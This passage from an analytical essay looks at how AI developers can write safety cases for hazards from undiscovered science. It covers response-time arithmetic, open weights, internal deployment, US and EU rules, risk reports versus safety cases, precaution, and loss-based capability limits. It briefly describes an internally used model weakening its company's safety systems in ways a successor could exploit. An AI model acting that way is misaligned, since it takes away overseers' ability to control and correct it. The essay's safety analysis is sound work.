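For the hazard that needs factories, the response is an international agreement to control a scarce material. The two-year margin is long enough to absorb a missed annual review, but not a failure like Germany's, where physicists knew about fission for more than three years without working out how a bomb would function. If working out the consequence takes 36 months instead of 6, the total is 78 months and the response is six months late.

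The hazard that needs only software is a new way to break encryption. Shutting down the model would not take the method away from attackers who already had it, so the response that matters is replacing the encryption, which takes 90 days in this example. If the developer counted a one-day shutdown as the response instead, the total would look much better, at 12 days, well inside the gap.

Banks could meet the deadline only by preparing before the discovery. If they had already installed a second encryption method and needed five days to switch to it, the total would be 16 days, the figure in the repaired claim. When the gap is a few weeks, most of the response has to be prepared before anyone knows which hazard it will address.

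Even 16 days against 21 is less reassuring than it looks, because the 21 days is only an average. Suppose that the gap varies from one discovery to the next and follows an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are commoner than long ones. The chance that it lasts less than 16 days is

1 − e^(−16/21) ≈ 0.53,

so the response would be late more often than not. Factories make long gaps more dependable, because they put a minimum on how quickly anyone can build the weapon. A developer should compare its response time with the shortest gap it can't rule out, and for software that may be close to zero.

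### Which stages does AI shorten?

AI can shorten the gap, though it won't speed up every stage equally. If it makes ideas and designs quick to produce, slower stages such as testing, checking and construction will limit the overall speed.

If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the gap shrinks from G to

G × (1 − f + f/s).

If half of the 72 months in the factory example goes on ideas and design, and AI makes that half six times faster, the gap falls to 42 months. The 48-month response, which had two years to spare, would then be six months late. The gap can't fall below the 36 months of construction, however fast the design work becomes. The software hazard has no such floor, and if AI speeds up 95 per cent of the work sixfold, the gap falls from 21 days to about four.

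Defenders can use AI too. If it helps them notice the discovery in one month and work out the consequence in another, the response to the factory hazard takes 32 months and is again ten months early. But AI does much less to speed up the remaining 30 months, when governments negotiate and inspectors visit sites. It also does much less to speed up the testing that banks must do before they trust new software with payments.

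If AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, the backlog could be a hazard, because an untested hypothesis might have a consequence that nobody has examined. The testing bottleneck protects people only while experiments are slow, so an automated laboratory would weaken that protection. Mathematics has hardly any of it, because a computer can check a proof almost at once.

The system under assessment may also make the discovery itself. Monitoring the scientific literature won't detect this, because the result will first appear in a conversation between the model and a user, or in the notes of an agent working alone. The developer holds these records, so it could in principle find out before anyone else, but only if a person or another AI system reads them and recognises what they mean. Meanwhile, the same model can immediately start turning the result into something that works. A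 developer therefore shouldn't base its estimate of the time between discovery and use on past human discoveries, because months often passed before the right person heard about them.

### Where the condition breaks down

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, because people can copy it and pass it on. They expect a safety case for it to need more foresight. The expiry date in the repaired claim loses most of its force here, since the case lapses in June 2027 but the copies keep working. A developer of open weights has to cover the whole period in which people might use them. If the yearly chance of a discovery that makes the model dangerous is 2 per cent, the chance over 20 years is

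1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

An old model may matter less as newer ones overtake it, and open weights let outside researchers look for dangers that the developer missed. A developer could therefore argue that its release adds little risk beyond that of the models people can already download. That may be true, but it puts no limit on the total risk. If every developer compares its model with the last release, the total can keep rising even though each increase looks small. A more cautious developer could first run the model on its own computers for a year and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. That would catch some surprises, but not those that depended on later science.

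Use inside the company is also a difficult case because the most capable models are usually used there first. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced many of the mathematical results of 2026. A safety case that begins at public release starts too late to cover such discoveries. Feakins and colleagues take the stronger position, insisting that a safety case should start with development.

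DeepMind's scheming case covers "internal deployment", but its reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers also describe how a model used internally might weaken the company's safety systems, intentionally or because staff rely on it too much, in ways its successor could exploit. Internal use ought to be the easiest to stop because the company controls every copy, but the people who would have to stop it depend on it for their work.

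The condition helps least with a harm whose first instance is catastrophic. A developer can't wait for an incident, so the response time has to be counted from a scientific signal, and there may not be one. Suppose the yearly chance of such a discovery is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a late response is 53 per cent, as in the software example. If a late response means catastrophe, the risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, more than 5,000 times the threshold of 10⁻⁷ in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. To meet that threshold, the chance of a late response would have to fall below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 rehearsals, all successful, to show this.

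For these harms, a developer needs to either give a bound that doesn't depend on the response, such as a limit on the material in a laboratory, or state that it has none.

### What the law requires

European and American rules already require some of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must explain why it considers a model's serious risks acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which is close to a list of voiding signals. The code calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as tests for known dangers. A signatory must update its report when it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined, and generally at least every six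 months for its most capable models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and to review it at least once a year. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material". A wholly new phenomenon isn't foreseeable, so a developer could leave it out and still comply.

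If a safety case names its assumptions, the developer can't easily argue later that the failure of one was unforeseeable. A developer can't describe an undiscovered factoring method, just as nobody in 2010 could have described Cas9's role in gene drives, but it can easily foresee that someone might discover one and break the assumption that none exists.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Both deadlines run from an incident, and much of the gap may have passed by then. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A review every six or twelve months would suit the hazard that needs factories.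 The hazard that needs only software could begin and end between two reviews, so for that one the duty to update the safety case when something changes matters much more than the review timetable.

### Should developers write safety cases at all?

Buhl and colleagues think that an explicit argument makes mistakes easier to find and lets people see how a change in the evidence affects the conclusion. The second benefit is valuable for undiscovered science because, if a discovery invalidates an assumption, a reviewer can trace every claim that relied on it. Computer scientists could do the same for results that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis if it were disproved. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though, that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work and that critics say they give false assurance.

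Britain's AISI took a similar view when it began its research. It didn't think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, but it wanted researchers to sketch parts of one early so that others could criticize them. It also observed that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence without an argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try. The same applies to a search for new hazards that finds none.

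In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt prefers risk reports, in which a company sets out the dangers it has found, to safety cases. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which collects several researchers' views, quotes his worry that writing a safety case puts people "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe".

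The Nimrod inquiry supports Greenblatt. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case belonged to a culture of "paper safety", with long documents, obscure language and an assumption from the start that the aircraft was safe. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because engineers collect evidence of risk for it throughout development.

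Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 framework, now takes a position between the two. He told the survey's author that writing safety cases had improved his understanding of AI risks. But he thinks risk reports are better for the near term, partly because safety cases take more work and would restrict developers more. He also doesn't expect companies to be able to give high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. He argues that people can't learn about this risk by trial and error, so everyone may be confused about how to assess it.

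The two sides are closer than they seem. Greenblatt accepts that a company might put a safety case inside its risk report for others to criticise, and that it should say so when it can no longer argue convincingly for safety. A conditional claim with an expiry date would fit easily into such a report. They disagree about what happens when the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. A risk report has no such default, so a company could admit it has no bound on the risk from novel hazards and release the model anyway.

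### Waiting until there is a bound

Precautionary writers argue that, by default, an activity should wait if nobody can bound a catastrophic hazard from it. Versions of this principle vary a great deal. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That allows precautions without requiring anyone to stop. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Kent in effect did this when he asked whether physicists would accept a collider whose risk was as large as their bound allowed.

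The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, since doing nothing carries risks too. An AI system that might find a new weapon might also find a vaccine. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, cites faster science, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI. They have a commercial interest, but the benefits are real. Critics also point out that hardly any laboratory could put an upper limit on the harm from everything it might discover, so applying the rule consistently would stop most research.

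A simple calculation shows why neither side persuades the other. Suppose that waiting a year costs B lives through delayed cures, that a catastrophe would cost L lives, and that waiting lowers its probability from p₁ to p₂. Waiting is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₂)·L > B.

If 8 billion lives are at risk and a year's delay would lose 10,000, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by just over one in a million. If the delay would lose a million lives, the reduction has to be at least 1 in 8,000. Precautionary writers can reply that even this is a small improvement to ask for, but nobody can measure a reduction that small. Waiting could also leave the probability unchanged if nobody uses the year to learn anything, or raise it if a less careful company gets there first.

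The case for waiting is strongest when the danger is specific, the benefits are few and there is a plan for the time gained. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting these conditions, because researchers can study the danger without creating the organism and few of the benefits depend on creating it. The biologists who met at Asilomar compromised between stopping and going ahead by putting most of the uncertain experiments under strict containment. A general research system is a much harder case, because its benefits are broad and nobody can say which discovery would be dangerous.

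Greenblatt thinks a company that couldn't make a high-assurance case would be unlikely to slow down on its own. If so, a strict default of waiting would work only if governments enforced it or the leading companies agreed to it together.

### Limiting capability instead

Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement of that kind on 30 November 2026. They want companies to set limits, adjusted over time, on how far AI may surpass people, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such a limit is attractive for undiscovered science because nobody has to list the hazards. It would restrain models that could find new weapons or new ciphers.

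The proposed yardstick comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Training starts with a long stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text piece by piece. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n pieces that actually appear, its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as unsure of the next piece as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes, Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and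 monitor AI behaviour.

According to figures from Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A model family would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. That might leave little time, so companies would have to agree on the limit and the milestone well before anyone reached the window.

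Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

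These objections are serious if the worry is scientific discovery, because the skills a research system needs come partly from the stage that perplexity leaves out. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can discover. Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, but the agreement would depend on choosing the right ones, and capability evaluations have the weaknesses that made a simple measure attractive.

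Companies would also have trouble comparing their numbers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. If two models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a word, but one treats it as a single piece and the other splits it in two, their losses per piece are 1.4 and 0.7. Measuring loss per character would correct for this difference. But OpenAI took its test text from its own code, so companies would also need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

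Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the OpenAI proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which would stop development until companies reached a milestone, but it is a fair warning about limits that companies can move whenever they judge their own safeguards good enough.

Even a firm limit on loss would not bound harm, because nobody knows how low a model's loss must be for it to make a dangerous discovery. Companies could also still run as many copies of a permitted model as they could afford. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and a limit on how well each one predicts text wouldn't have reduced that number.
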